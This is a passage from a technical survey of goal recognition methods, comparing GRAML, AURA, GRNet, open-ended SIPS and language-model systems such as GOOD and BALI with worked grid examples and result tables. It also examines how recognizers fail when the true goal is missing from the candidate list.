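A combination can work in the grid example. Suppose that the base goals are A, at (0,4), and C, at (4,0), that the new goal is B, at (4,4), and that the recognizer takes a plain average of the values for A and C. With a reward of 100 at the goal and γ = 0.9, stepping north from the start is worth 72.9 for A and 59.0 for C, and stepping east is worth 59.0 for A and 72.9 for C. Both steps average 66.0, while south and west average 59.0, so the combination correctly prefers north and east for a walker going to B.

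The combination fails at (2,2), halfway to B. North and west lead towards A, and south and east lead towards C, so all four directions average 66.0 and none is preferred. A third base goal near B, such as (4,3), would restore the preference for north and east. How well the method works therefore depends on whether the base goals happen to be close to later goals.

### Learning which runs lead to the same place

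GRAML (Goal Recognition As Metric Learning) learns to judge whether two runs are heading for the same goal, so it doesn't need a policy for a new goal.

Training starts with agents that have learned to reach a set of base goals. GRAML has them produce many pairs of runs, removes parts of each run at random, and labels a pair 1 if both runs lead to the same goal and 0 otherwise. It then trains a Siamese network, which consists of two identical copies of one network with shared weights. Each copy is a recurrent network, which reads a run step by step and turns it into a short list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two runs with embeddings v and w is

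exp(−Σ |vᵢ − wᵢ|),

which is 1 if the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. If two embeddings differ by 0.1 in total, the similarity is 0.90. The training penalty for this pair is 0.1 if the runs lead to the same goal and 2.35 if they don't, so training pulls runs to the same goal together and pushes the others apart.

When a new goal arrives, GRAML needs at least one example run that reaches it. An expert can supply the examples, a planner can find them by simulating many possible futures, or a goal-conditioned policy from the learning phase can generate them. GRAML then embeds the observed run and picks the goal whose examples are most similar to it on average. Shamir and Mirsky call the version with separate agents for each base goal BG-GRAML and the version with a single goal-conditioned agent GC-GRAML.

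Before comparing runs, GRAML cuts each example to the length of the observed run, which improved accuracy in the experiments. But the cut removes the part that shows where the example ended. Suppose the only example for B goes east first. Its first two steps are identical to those of the example for C, so after two steps, a walker who heads for B by going north gets the same score for B as for C. More examples per goal would help, but they would take proportionally longer to produce.

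Shamir and Mirsky tested GRAML in six simulated environments: two grids, two mazes in which a force pushes a ball around, a car park and a robot arm. Each list had three to nine goals, about five on average, and each environment supplied about 200 recognition problems. The simulated actors behaved imperfectly, and different learning algorithms produced the examples and the test runs. The table gives accuracy when the recognizer was given the first part of each run, with the grids and the mazes averaged.

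| Environment | Recognizer | 30% seen | 50% seen | 70% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | BG-GRAML | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Grids | GRAQL | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Mazes | BG-GRAML | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Mazes | DRACO | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Car park | GC-GRAML | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Car park | GC-DRACO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Robot arm | GC-GRAML | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
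| Robot arm | GC-DRACO | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

GRAML was usually a few points less accurate than the baseline on the grids and in the mazes, where the baseline trained on the listed goals. In the other two environments the baseline was GC-DRACO, a variant of DRACO with a single goal-conditioned policy, so those results don't show how much accuracy GRAML loses by skipping the training for each goal.

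GRAML adapted to new goals much faster than GRAQL and DRACO. GRAQL on the grids and DRACO in the mazes both exceeded a two-hour limit while adapting to a list of goals, and DRACO needed ten hours for five goals in the car park. GC-GRAML adapted in 36 seconds in the car park and 87 seconds with the arm. BG-GRAML's adaptation time counts as zero in these tests because an expert supplied the examples. Finding them with a planner on the grids took about 75 seconds per goal. The paper also lists GC-DRACO as exceeding the limit, which is hard to explain because that method trains its policy before any list arrives.

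### One policy for many goals or many worlds

*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) extends the problem so that the domain can change as well as the goals. The recognizer starts with rough information about the kinds of domain it may face, and it carries a memory from one problem to the next. The paper presents two versions of a recognizer called AURA.

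GC-AURA works in a fixed domain. It trains one goal-conditioned policy, with a new random goal in every practice run, so the policy learns how its actions should vary with the goal. When a list of goals arrives, the recognizer can feed each new goal into the policy. It can also train the policy a little more on an unusual goal, or retrieve a policy saved from an earlier problem. To infer the goal, it compares the observed actions with the policy's actions, as DRACO does.

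In the robot arm test, each problem had four possible targets, and the recognizer saw 10% of the movement, with random commands mixed in at various rates. GC-AURA's general policy took about 1,400 rounds of training to become nearly optimal, compared with about 400 for each DRACO policy, so the general policy needs less training in total when there are four or more goals. GC-AURA recognized every target correctly after 600 rounds, with no extra training for the new targets, while DRACO's policies did worse after 400 rounds per target.

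Meta-AURA is designed for domains that change. It uses meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a little training can adapt to many different tasks. The algorithm copies the starting weights, trains the copy briefly on one practice world and measures how well it performs. After repeating this for several worlds, it adjusts the starting weights so that briefly trained copies would perform better. A new goal still requires training, but less than it would without meta-learning.

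The practice worlds were 9 by 9 grids that differed in the positions of the goal and up to four lava tiles. Meta-AURA then trained for about 100 rounds per goal, compared with 350 for DRACO and 700 for GRAQL. With 10% of the run visible, Meta-AURA's F-score was 0.90 for both two and three goals, while DRACO scored 1.00 and 0.90, respectively. With 30% visible, all three learned recognizers had perfect scores.

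In the maze tests, Meta-AURA practised on small mazes with various layouts, then moved to a larger one with four rooms. After 500 rounds per goal, it scored 0.90 after seeing 1% of the run, compared with 0.40 for DRACO after 1,000 rounds. The gap is less impressive than it looks because each score comes from only ten problems, of which DRACO got about four right and Meta-AURA nine. With 3% visible, the scores were 0.90 and 1.00.

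Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky froze Meta-AURA's shared weights during these tests to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new goals erases earlier learning. The recognizer therefore didn't keep improving from one problem to the next, although the definition allows it to. Both versions also need a simulator that supplies rewards for training.

### The methods side by side

In a 2025 benchmark, Shamir and colleagues ran the same tests on these recognizers in Gymnasium, a standard toolkit of simulated environments for reinforcement learning. They used the design from Shamir and Mirsky's tests of GRAML, in which the test goals differ from the base goals. Each cell below gives accuracy after the first half of the run, then after the full run.

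| Environment | DRACO, trained on each goal | BG-GRAML | GC-GRAML | GC-AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.86, 0.98 | 0.95, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.90 | 0.84, 0.98 |
| Car park | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Maze with four rooms | 0.79, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.97 | 0.22, 0.22 |
| Maze with a central obstacle | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.42, 0.80 | 0.52, 0.60 | 0.25, 0.25 |

GC-AURA matched DRACO only on the robot arm, where its developers had tested it. In the four-room maze, its accuracy was 0.219 at every level of visibility, about what guessing among five goals would give. A recognizer that always named the same goal would produce this pattern. GC-DRACO's results were almost identical. The arm's reward increases gradually as it approaches the target, while the mazes give no useful signal until the ball is near the goal, so the goal-conditioned policy may never have learned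 to navigate them. But GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy and did well in the same maze, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

Shamir and Mirsky found that GC-GRAML recognized goals in the car park more accurately than BG-GRAML, and they attributed this to GC-GRAML's training on 20 base goals instead of 5. In the benchmark, however, BG-GRAML scored 0.93 and GC-GRAML 0.54 in the car park when the recognizer saw 30% of the run. Good example runs can apparently matter as much as the number of base goals.

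Goal-conditioned training also requires a simulator that lets the designer set the goal for each practice run and shows that goal to the learner. The benchmark's two grid environments don't support this yet, so GC-AURA and GC-GRAML can't run in them.

### How new are the new goals?

In all these tests, a new goal is a new place. According to the appendix to *GRAML*, the goals are squares on a grid, points in a maze, points that a robot's hand can reach, and parking spaces with the direction the car must face. The mathematics behind GC-AURA has the same restriction, because the designer fixes a space of possible goals along with the domain, and every list of goals must come from that space. A policy that takes coordinates as input can accept coordinates it has never seen, but it can't accept a goal like "make soup", which isn't a set of coordinates.

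The examples that motivate this research are more varied. Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky describe an assistant that infers which baking ingredients a person needs and, in another task, which book the person wants. Meta-AURA couldn't move between those tasks because it assumes that all its worlds share the same states and actions. Shamir and Mirsky warn that even when all the goals are places, GRAML may fail to recognize goals in regions that the base goals don't cover. Accuracy in the car park also fell as the list of new goals grew.

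In principle, GRAML could handle any kind of goal, because a designer adds a new goal by giving an example run rather than coordinates. But the network learns during training which differences between runs to ignore. If it is trained only on goals of reaching a place, it learns to treat all routes to B as alike. If a designer then adds the goal "collect the parcel at C and take it to B", the network may not distinguish a run that achieves it from an ordinary walk to B. Nobody has tested GRAML on a goal of this kind.

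The best evidence that a recognizer can handle a wider range of goals comes from GRNet, which Mattia Chiari and colleagues introduced in 2023. GRNet trains a recurrent network on many solved recognition problems from one planning domain. The network estimates how likely each fact in the domain is to be part of the actor's goal, and GRNet scores each candidate goal by the facts it contains. It can therefore accept any list of goals made from those facts, including combinations it has never seen, without further training. For example, if the goals are words spelled with lettered blocks, it can accept a new word.

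To do this, GRNet needs a long learning phase and a complete list of facts. Continuous worlds have no such list unless the designer divides them into cells. A planner is also limited to goals that the domain can express. If the kitchen's domain has no fact for whether a dish is vegetarian, neither recognizer can accept "make a vegetarian soup" until somebody adds that fact and, for GRNet, trains the network again.

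## Where can the candidate goals come from?

A planning-based recognizer can consider any goal that its domain can express, but listing them all to avoid missing the true goal soon becomes impractical. A goal can be any combination of facts, and 20 facts have 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, combinations. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method needs two planner calls per goal, or about 2.1 million calls. The fastest planner in their intrusion-detection tests took about 0.2 seconds per call, so checking every goal would take nearly five days. Each extra fact doubles the time, and even a world of six lettered blocks needs 36 facts to record what each block rests on.

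Many combinations are impossible, such as a cup that is both full and empty, but Pattison and Long point out in *Domain Independent Goal Recognition* (2010) that finding the impossible ones is as hard as planning. A complete list also makes the observed actions less useful for telling goals apart, because any state an optimal actor has reached could have been its goal. After the walker's two steps north on the grid, "the walker is at (0,2)" explains the steps as well as destination A does. The recognizer therefore needs some knowledge of what actors usually want, to shorten the list or to rank its entries.

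### Lists built by rule or from past behaviour

Most designers write the list of candidate goals by hand, which works well in settings with few options, like an airport. Even recent recognizers, such as the one in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, start from a finite set of candidates and may need extra planner calls for each one.

A rule can generate a longer list of goals. In the 2010 intrusion-detection problems, a hacker can gain access to a server, vandalize it or steal information from it. Ramírez and Geffner wrote one fact for each type of attack on each server and listed the combinations of up to three attacks on three servers. A rule like this includes combinations that nobody has seen, but the list grows quickly with the number of servers. With all 20 of the domain's servers, there are 60 possible attacks. Choosing one, two or three of them gives 36,050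 goals, which would take about four hours of planner calls. The rule also can't produce a goal that isn't made of these attacks, such as using a server to send spam.

Lesh and Etzioni (1995), in *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer*, used patterns to cover more goals with fewer entries. Their recognizer took as input the commands people typed into a Unix shell, and a single pattern, "find a file with some name", stood for every possible file name. The list had 249 patterns, made up of 129 kinds of file search, 15 other goals and the 105 pairs of those 15. After each command, the recognizer removed any goal that a command seen so far couldn't help to achieve. For example, searching the text of a paper doesn't help anyone find a free printer.

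This rarely left a single goal. When people looked for a file named "core", more than half of the patterns remained, because changing directories and listing files are useful in almost any file search. When people looked for a file by its contents and the end of its name, 37 patterns remained, but all 37 involved finding a file that contains some word. The recognizer reached this point an average of 12 commands before the person finished, so an assistant could have begun to help without knowing the full goal.

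Lesh and Etzioni also proposed a way to handle goals that combine many conditions. The recognizer stores only the most specific and least specific goals that still fit, which together represent all the goals in between. For some classes of goals, n checks are enough to judge 2ⁿ goals, so 20 checks would cover about a million. The recognizer finds which goals are possible but not which are likely, and it still assumes that the true goal matches one of its patterns.

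Records of past behaviour can supply the missing probabilities. Blaylock and Allen (2004) used statistics from a collection of recorded behaviour, and their recognizer's running time grew only linearly with the number of goal patterns. According to Pattison and Long, an earlier recognizer by Blaylock and Allen needed training examples with explicitly defined goals, while a system by Lesh adapted to people's recent behaviour without being given their goals. A recognizer trained on past behaviour learns what people have tended to do, which helps with a cook's usual recipes but not with an improvised dish.

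Pattison and Long's recognizer, AUTOGRAPH, works without a list or records. It gives each fact a separate probability of being part of the goal, so it stores 20 numbers instead of a million. The starting probabilities come from the structure of the domain. If an action can make a fact true but no action requires it or undoes it, the fact gets a high probability, because achieving it has no other use. The fact that a package is in a truck gets a low probability, because it is usually a step towards delivery. After each observed action, AUTOGRAPH estimates the distance to every fact. It raises the probability of facts that are now closer and generally sets it to zero for facts that are now further away. It then builds a goal from the most probable facts that can be true together.

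AUTOGRAPH was tested on five standard planning domains. After a quarter of the plan, 33% of the facts it proposed were part of the true goal, and it had found 13% of the facts in that goal. By the end of the plan, these figures were 70% and 85%. Many of the errors at the end were side effects. In one domain, AUTOGRAPH treated a truck's final position as a goal, although the truck had only stopped there after its last delivery.

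Treating facts as independent also discards the relations between them. If the actor is spelling a word with blocks, the position of one letter gives a lot of information about the positions of the others, but AUTOGRAPH would treat each position separately.

### Rewards that multiply with the data

Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of goals, but most methods assume that one reward function explains all the demonstrations. If some walkers are going to B and others to C, a single reward may describe neither group. A designer could sort the walks into a fixed number of groups, but would have to know how many kinds of walker there are.

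Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, infer the number of reward functions from the data. They combine Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with a Dirichlet process, a prior over ways of dividing data into groups. Under this prior, the next demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size and starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant, α.

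Suppose ten walks have gone to B and two to C, and α is 1. The next walk belongs to the B group with prior probability 10/13, to the C group with probability 2/13 and to a new group with probability 1/13. If the walk then goes to A, it fits the existing rewards badly, with a likelihood of, say, 0.0001 under each of them, compared with 0.01 on average under a new reward drawn from the prior. The probability of a new group rises from 8% to 89%, so the method has found a destination that nobody listed. With α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 5 for 100 demonstrations and 7 or 8 for 1,000.

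*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses a similar prior to divide the observations into smaller groups, so that a much simpler reward can explain each one. For example, a walk to C and then on to B is hard to explain with one simple reward, but easy to explain as one stretch that ends at C and another that ends at B.

The designer no longer lists the goals, but in most methods still limits them by choosing the features from which every new reward must be built. Suppose drivers avoid a street because of its potholes, and the features record only speed, lanes and road type. However many groups the method creates, it can explain this behaviour only through one of those features, for example as a dislike of narrow roads.

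The usual weighted sum of features adds another restriction. Suppose a driver minds being in the right-hand lane only when there is a lorry ahead. If one feature is 1 in the right-hand lane and another is 1 when there is a lorry ahead, neither matters alone, so each weight must be 0, but the two weights must also add up to a negative number, which is impossible.

Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* solves this by constructing features such as "in the right-hand lane and behind a lorry" from simpler ones, so the designer supplies only the simple features. But 20 simple features have the same 1,048,575 combinations as 20 facts, so the method needs a prior to guide its search. It also can't construct a feature for potholes if the simple features describe only lanes and lorries.

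### Proposing goals as the actor moves

When a friend walks to the kitchen, a few possible goals come to mind, and the friend's next movements rule some out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues turned this into the model that tracked only a few candidate words in their spelling experiment. It is called open-ended SIPS, short for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps a small number of candidate goals, N, and updates them after every action:

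1. A proposer suggests N new goals that would complete something the actor has already achieved. If somebody has boiled water, it might suggest tea.
2. For each new goal, the algorithm simulates how an actor with that goal would have planned from the beginning, and gives the goal a weight according to how well these plans explain all the actions so far.
3. For each older goal, it multiplies the existing weight by the probability of the latest action.
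4. It draws N goals from the combined collection, favouring those with high weights, and merges duplicates.

The algorithm also multiplies a new goal's weight by the goal's prior probability and divides it by the probability that the proposer would generate that goal. If two words are equally good explanations but the proposer generates one of them three times as often, each copy of that word gets a third of the weight that each copy of the other gets. Without this correction, how often the proposer generates a goal would count as evidence about the actor.

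In the paper's example, an actor spelling a word with lettered blocks puts I on top of N and K, and the proposer suggests "pink". The actor then puts T on top of P. P is still a natural letter to put before "ink", so a proposer working alone would keep suggesting "pink". But someone who wanted to spell "pink" would now have to take T off again.

If picking up a block and stacking it are separate actions, and P and T both start on the table, picking up T makes the route to "pink" two steps longer. Stacking it on P adds two more. With β = 1, the value that best fitted people's guesses, each action is about 7.4 times less likely than the best alternative if the goal is "pink", and the two together are about 55 times less likely. "Pink" therefore loses most of its weight and usually drops out in the next draw.

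The proposer in these tests was a model of which letters tend to follow which, fitted to English word frequencies. It usually proposed words that would complete the tower the actor had just added to. If that tower didn't look like the start or end of a word, the proposer allowed for the possibility that the actor was moving a block to reach one underneath.

Open-ended SIPS simulates planning only for the goals it has proposed, so, unlike exact inference, it doesn't need more computation as the number of possible goals grows.

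### What people guessed

Each participant watched 8 of the spelling experiment's 16 scenarios, pausing at set points to type any words they thought likely and remove those they had given up on. They were told only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. They earned more if they were right with fewer guesses.

Each method's score was its overlap with people's guesses, which is the probability that the two distributions share divided by the total probability that either covers. Suppose people divide their guesses equally between "take" and "fake", and a model divides its probability equally between "take" and "make". The two distributions share 0.5 out of a total of 1.5, so the overlap is 0.33.

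| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Open-ended SIPS, 2 to 50 candidates | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inference over 145 to 807 words | 0.31 |
| Proposals alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

The methods differ only slightly, and the scenarios that separate them are more informative. Some scenarios made an otherwise plausible word an irrational goal, as in the "pink" example. In one, the actor stacked M on F, which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People and both inverse-planning methods took this into account, but the proposer alone did not. Across these scenarios, people and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate than proposals alone.

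Garden-path scenarios, in which the first few actions seem to spell one word but turn out to be preparation for another, test the opposite weakness. Exact inference should handle them because it considers the true word from the start and can raise its probability as soon as the evidence supports it. A method that tracks only two candidates has to propose the true word before it can assign it any probability. In one scenario, both the participants and open-ended SIPS held on to "atom" and "custom" after being misled. Observers who considered hundreds of words at once would be less likely to get stuck.

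People were even slower than the algorithm to abandon a misleading word, especially when the algorithm had many candidates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may not generate new ideas at every step. The algorithm matched people's guesses most closely when it had only two candidates.

The proposer's quality also mattered. A cruder version, which completed a tower chosen at random from those on the table, had an overlap of 0.21 to 0.23 on its own. Adding inverse planning raised this to between 0.29 and 0.32, so checking proposals makes up for some but not all of a proposer's weakness.

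### Language models as proposers

The letter model works only for spelling, but a language model can propose goals in a kitchen, a shop or an office without special training for each. Language models can also score goals that a designer supplies, as in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*.

The method most similar to open-ended SIPS is in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). In one example, Carol has to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise party without knowing what Alice likes to eat. A language model reads a description of their workplace and generates 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes. As Alice acts, the method estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis and explicitly updates the hypotheses' probabilities.

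*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), a system that uses a language model to infer goals from conversation. A shopping assistant might begin with the goal "buy cake ingredients". After a few questions, the language model replaces this with "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12" and adds "don't buy dairy". GOOD keeps several such sets of goals, removes those that have become unlikely and passes the most likely to the part of the system that chooses actions.

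One version of GOOD ranks the sets by asking the language model which of two fits the conversation better. A clear win adds 2 to a set's winning score, and a clear loss adds 2 to its losing score. A tie adds 1 to either the winning or the losing score of both sets. GOOD uses these scores to estimate each set's hidden win rate, with a Beta distribution representing its uncertainty about that rate. It acts on a set when the distribution's average is at least 85% and its variance is at most 2%. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, with an average of 87.5% and a variance of 1.2%.

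These numbers measure how consistently the language model picks one set, which isn't confidence in the usual sense because the model may consistently pick the wrong one. Comparing the same sets again reduces the variance even if the user has said nothing new.

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that used the whole conversation but kept no explicit list of goals. Language models played the users, following written profiles such as a shopper who is allergic to nuts and likes lemon cake. Human raters gave the agent's shopping baskets an average of 65%, and those from the two versions of GOOD 75% and 77%. For a simulated household robot, the agent scored 44% and the two versions of GOOD scored 63% and 62%. Tracking goals improved the results, but the scores measure the quality of the baskets and the robot's work, not whether GOOD identified the user's goals.

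### Asking when actions aren't enough

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), a system that infers a person's goals from their speech and actions. If a person asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and then fetches oats and fruit, a language model might propose fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait as goals. BALI scores each goal against everything the person has said and done, and revises the list after every action. To choose the robot's next action, it looks a few steps ahead and picks the sequence that best supports the likely goals and stated preferences.

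The robot can also ask a question. BALI measures its uncertainty as the entropy of the goal probabilities,

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

and asks when H > C × log n, where n is the number of plausible goals and C is the cost of interrupting. The cost is highest immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which stops the robot from asking constantly. Since log n is the largest entropy that n goals can have, the rule compares C with the robot's uncertainty as a share of the maximum. If four goals have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this share is 0.68. The robot asks if C has fallen to 0.5 but waits if C is still 0.9.

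BALI chooses a question by estimating how much each one would reduce the entropy on average. "Warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from parfait completely. The estimate assumes that all answers are equally likely, so it can overstate how useful a question is. Suppose oatmeal and porridge each have a probability of 0.45 and parfait has 0.1. The answer to "Warm or chilled?" will probably be "warm", which doesn't help the robot tell oatmeal from porridge. The true average reduction is 0.32, but BALI's estimate is 0.60.

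Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The recipes took about 23 steps on average. The robot had the full list of recipes in the closed case but didn't know them in the open case. The table shows how often its top guess was right, averaged over the steps of a session, and how many unnecessary steps the robot caused. All the rows use the smaller of the two language models the team tested.

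| Method | Open: right goal | Open: extra steps | Closed: right goal | Closed: extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model choosing actions directly | 56.4% | 13.1 | 53.5% | 6.2 |
| GOOD | 56.7% | 13.4 | 49.1% | 5.0 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 4.9 | 62.5% | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 4.1 | 64.0% | 1.6 |

Another baseline, which used only the person's actions, not their words, caused 11.8 extra steps in the open case and 2.1 in the closed one. In the closed case it had a library of ways to make each dish, but in the open case it relied on a language model's estimate of what usually comes next.

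In the open case, BALI without questions identified the right goal barely more often than the language model alone, although its actions were much more useful. Most of its gain in accuracy came from asking about two questions per session on average. When several dishes begin the same way, the robot can learn more from one answer than from many further actions.

Accuracy is hard to compare between the open and closed cases because a general description of a dish may count as correct in the open case, while the closed case requires a particular recipe. This may be why knowing the list lowered the accuracy of BALI with questions by 11 points and GOOD's by nearly 8. The number of extra steps is a more reliable comparison, and the list reduced them for every method. When BALI also had a library of ways to make each recipe, its accuracy with questions reached 95.0% and the extra steps disappeared.

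The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm, but only in three demonstrations with members of their research group. Each decision took 12 to 14 seconds.

### Does a proposer remove the limit?

Open-ended SIPS takes its candidate goals from a dictionary rather than a list of 5 to 20 words, and bases its prior on the dictionary's word frequencies. A goal outside the dictionary, such as a surname or an invented word, therefore has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can make it more likely. One group of scenarios used longer or less common words, such as "chump" and "wizard", but these were also in the dictionary.

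The proposer's estimate of which goals are common can also be wrong. Ordinary word frequencies matched people's guesses poorly, because people playing a word game consider a wider range of words than they use in everyday writing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues improved the match by making rare words more likely, and they suggest building the proposer from people's guesses instead.

Drawing more proposals helps with rare goals, but not with goals that have no chance of being proposed. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the true goal, drawing two per action over 20 actions gives a 33% chance of including it at least once, and drawing 50 per action makes that almost certain.

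A language model has a far larger vocabulary than any dictionary of goals, so it gives few everyday goals a probability of zero. But BALI was tested on ordinary dishes that a language model would know well, and the recipes were new to the robot only in the sense that nobody had listed them. Ma and colleagues note that language-model agents have trouble with uncommon or personal requirements that rarely appear in their training data. Unlike a recognizer that only watches, GOOD can ask the user about these requirements and get information that its proposer lacks.

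Persiani and Hellström, in *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, state the general problem that an observer can only build models of an actor from the symbols and models it already has. An observer that sees a person walking down a hallway may infer that the person is heading for a location or for another person, depending on which models it has. The paper's algorithm searches for combinations of beliefs and goals that make the observed actions rational. In tests with four possible goals, it found the right one 93% of the time after seeing 30% of the actions.

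Inverse planning can test only the proposed goals that its planning domain can describe. It can reject "pink" because a planner can work out what spelling "pink" would require. If a language model proposes "make something that reminds her of home", a planner has no facts with which to test it. GOOD and BALI can consider such goals because they use language models to judge goals as well as propose them. However, they lose an independent check on the proposer, since a judge trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Neither kind of check is designed to detect when none of the proposed goals fits.

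## What happens when the true goal is not on the list?

Most recognizers can't report that no goal on the list fits, because the usual definition of the problem rules this case out. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, require the list to include the actor's true goal. They also define a solution as a nonempty subset of the list, so "none of them" is not a permitted answer. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, acknowledge that their definition also assumes the true goal is on the list. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* makes the same assumption.

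Older plan recognition relied on closed-world assumptions in the same way. The rules in Kautz's plan library give the steps of each activity, such as getting a gun for hunting or robbing a bank, but they don't let a system infer the activity from a step. Kautz therefore adds the assumption that every step belongs to some larger activity in the library. The system can infer hunting or robbery from getting a gun only under this assumption, which also makes it wrongly conclude that a collector buying an antique rifle is doing one or the other. Kautz noted that Bayesian methods make a similar assumption when they treat their hypotheses as exhaustive.

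### A walker with another destination

Suppose the walker starts at (0,0), takes two steps north and then four steps west, to a place at (−4,2) that nobody listed. The candidates are still A at (0,4), B at (4,4) and C at (4,0). With equal priors and β = 1, the action-by-action formula gives these results:

| Steps so far | Likelihood if the goal is A | Likelihood under a random walk | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
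|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 north | 0.51 | 0.063 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 2 north, 2 west | 0.0029 | 0.0039 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2 north, 4 west | 0.00001 | 0.00024 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The probability of A rises when the walker turns west, although the turn leads away from A. From (0,2), one direction leads towards A and two lead towards B. This leaves less probability for a step in a wrong direction under B, so the first step west has probability 0.10 under A and 0.06 under B. Every later step west has probability 0.06 under all three goals, so the probability of A would still be 0.80 if the walker continued west for a hundred steps.

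Meanwhile, every goal on the list becomes a poor fit for the observed steps. A random walk, which picks each direction with probability 1/4, explains the first four steps better than A does, and the first six about 24 times better. The recognizer loses this information when it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 over the list.

The 2010 cost-difference method fails in a similar way, giving A and B about 0.5 each no matter how far west the walker goes. The 2009 test would reject all three goals, as it rejected every goal in the Noisy Walk.

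### Adding "none of these"

The simplest repair is to add a hypothesis that the goal is none of those listed. It needs a prior and a likelihood. Suppose its prior is 0.1, which leaves 0.3 for each listed goal, and its likelihood is that of a random walk. Its probability then changes as follows:

| Steps so far | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|
| 2 north | 0.03 |
| 2 north, 1 west | 0.08 |
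| 2 north, 2 west | 0.27 |
| 2 north, 3 west | 0.60 |
| 2 north, 4 west | 0.86 |

The prior affects how soon the recognizer detects that the true goal is missing. With a prior of 0.01, the probability of "none of these" is 0.03 after four steps, 0.37 after six, and 0.91 after eight. Each further step west multiplies the odds of "none of these" by about 4.2, so a prior ten times smaller delays detection by less than two steps.

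The likelihood matters more because it determines what "none of these" means. A random walk is what Boltzmann rationality with β = 0 produces, whatever the goal. The 0.86 is therefore as much evidence for an actor who wants to reach A but moves at random as for one with an unlisted goal.

A designer can describe an unlisted goal more precisely, for example by treating the 165 other cells within six rows and six columns of the start as equally likely goals. Under this hypothesis, the six steps have a likelihood of at least 0.0014, about six times that of a random walk, because they form a shortest route to several of those cells. "None of these" then has a probability of at least 0.97.

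This version also separates purposeful walkers from aimless ones. If a walker goes north, east, south and west, returning to the start, the steps have a likelihood of 0.0039 under a random walk and at most 0.0018 under any distant destination. A recognizer could include both hypotheses. But the designer now has to specify where an unlisted goal might be, which is easy on a grid and much harder in a kitchen.

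### Removing the true goal in a test

Few researchers have tested recognizers on actors whose goal isn't listed. The standard test problems that Abdelwahed and colleagues criticize always list the true goal.

An appendix to *WoRD* contains the most direct recent test. WoRD uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to generate typical paths to any given destination. It compares the observed movement with generated paths to each candidate. The test world is a 10-metre square with one round obstacle and two destinations. In 200 runs, the team removed the true destination from the list, leaving the other one and two candidates far from the actor's path. The table shows how much probability each method gave its top candidate at the end of these runs.

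| Method | Average probability of the top candidate | Runs in which it was at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% |
| Distance and heading only | 0.98 | 95% |
| Online Waypoint Recognizer | 1.00 | 100% |

The Online Waypoint Recognizer tracks the actor with a separate motion model for each candidate, and it assigned full confidence to a wrong destination every time. WoRD did better, with confidence that almost never exceeded 0.9. But its average of 0.80 is still far above one third, the probability each of three equally likely candidates would get. A planner that acts on anything above 0.75 would often act on a wrong destination. WoRD also rescales its probabilities over the list, so it cannot reject all three candidates.

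A longer list is less likely to omit the true goal, but it can make recognition less accurate. When the team added six irrelevant destinations to the two true ones, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93% to 75%. The share of moments at which it gave a wrong destination a probability of at least 0.92 rose from 0 to 30%.

Elhadad and colleagues name the fixed list of candidate goals as the first of GRAIL's limitations. They suggest that recognising goals outside the list would need novelty detection, goal discovery or hypotheses generated on the fly, and leave this for future work. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a person has given a robot a plan and only some of their goals. A language model reads the planning files and has to name all of the person's goals. However, the prompts tell the model that the person's goals may differ from the specified ones, or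 that some are missing, so it doesn't have to notice this by itself.

### A reward function with a missing feature

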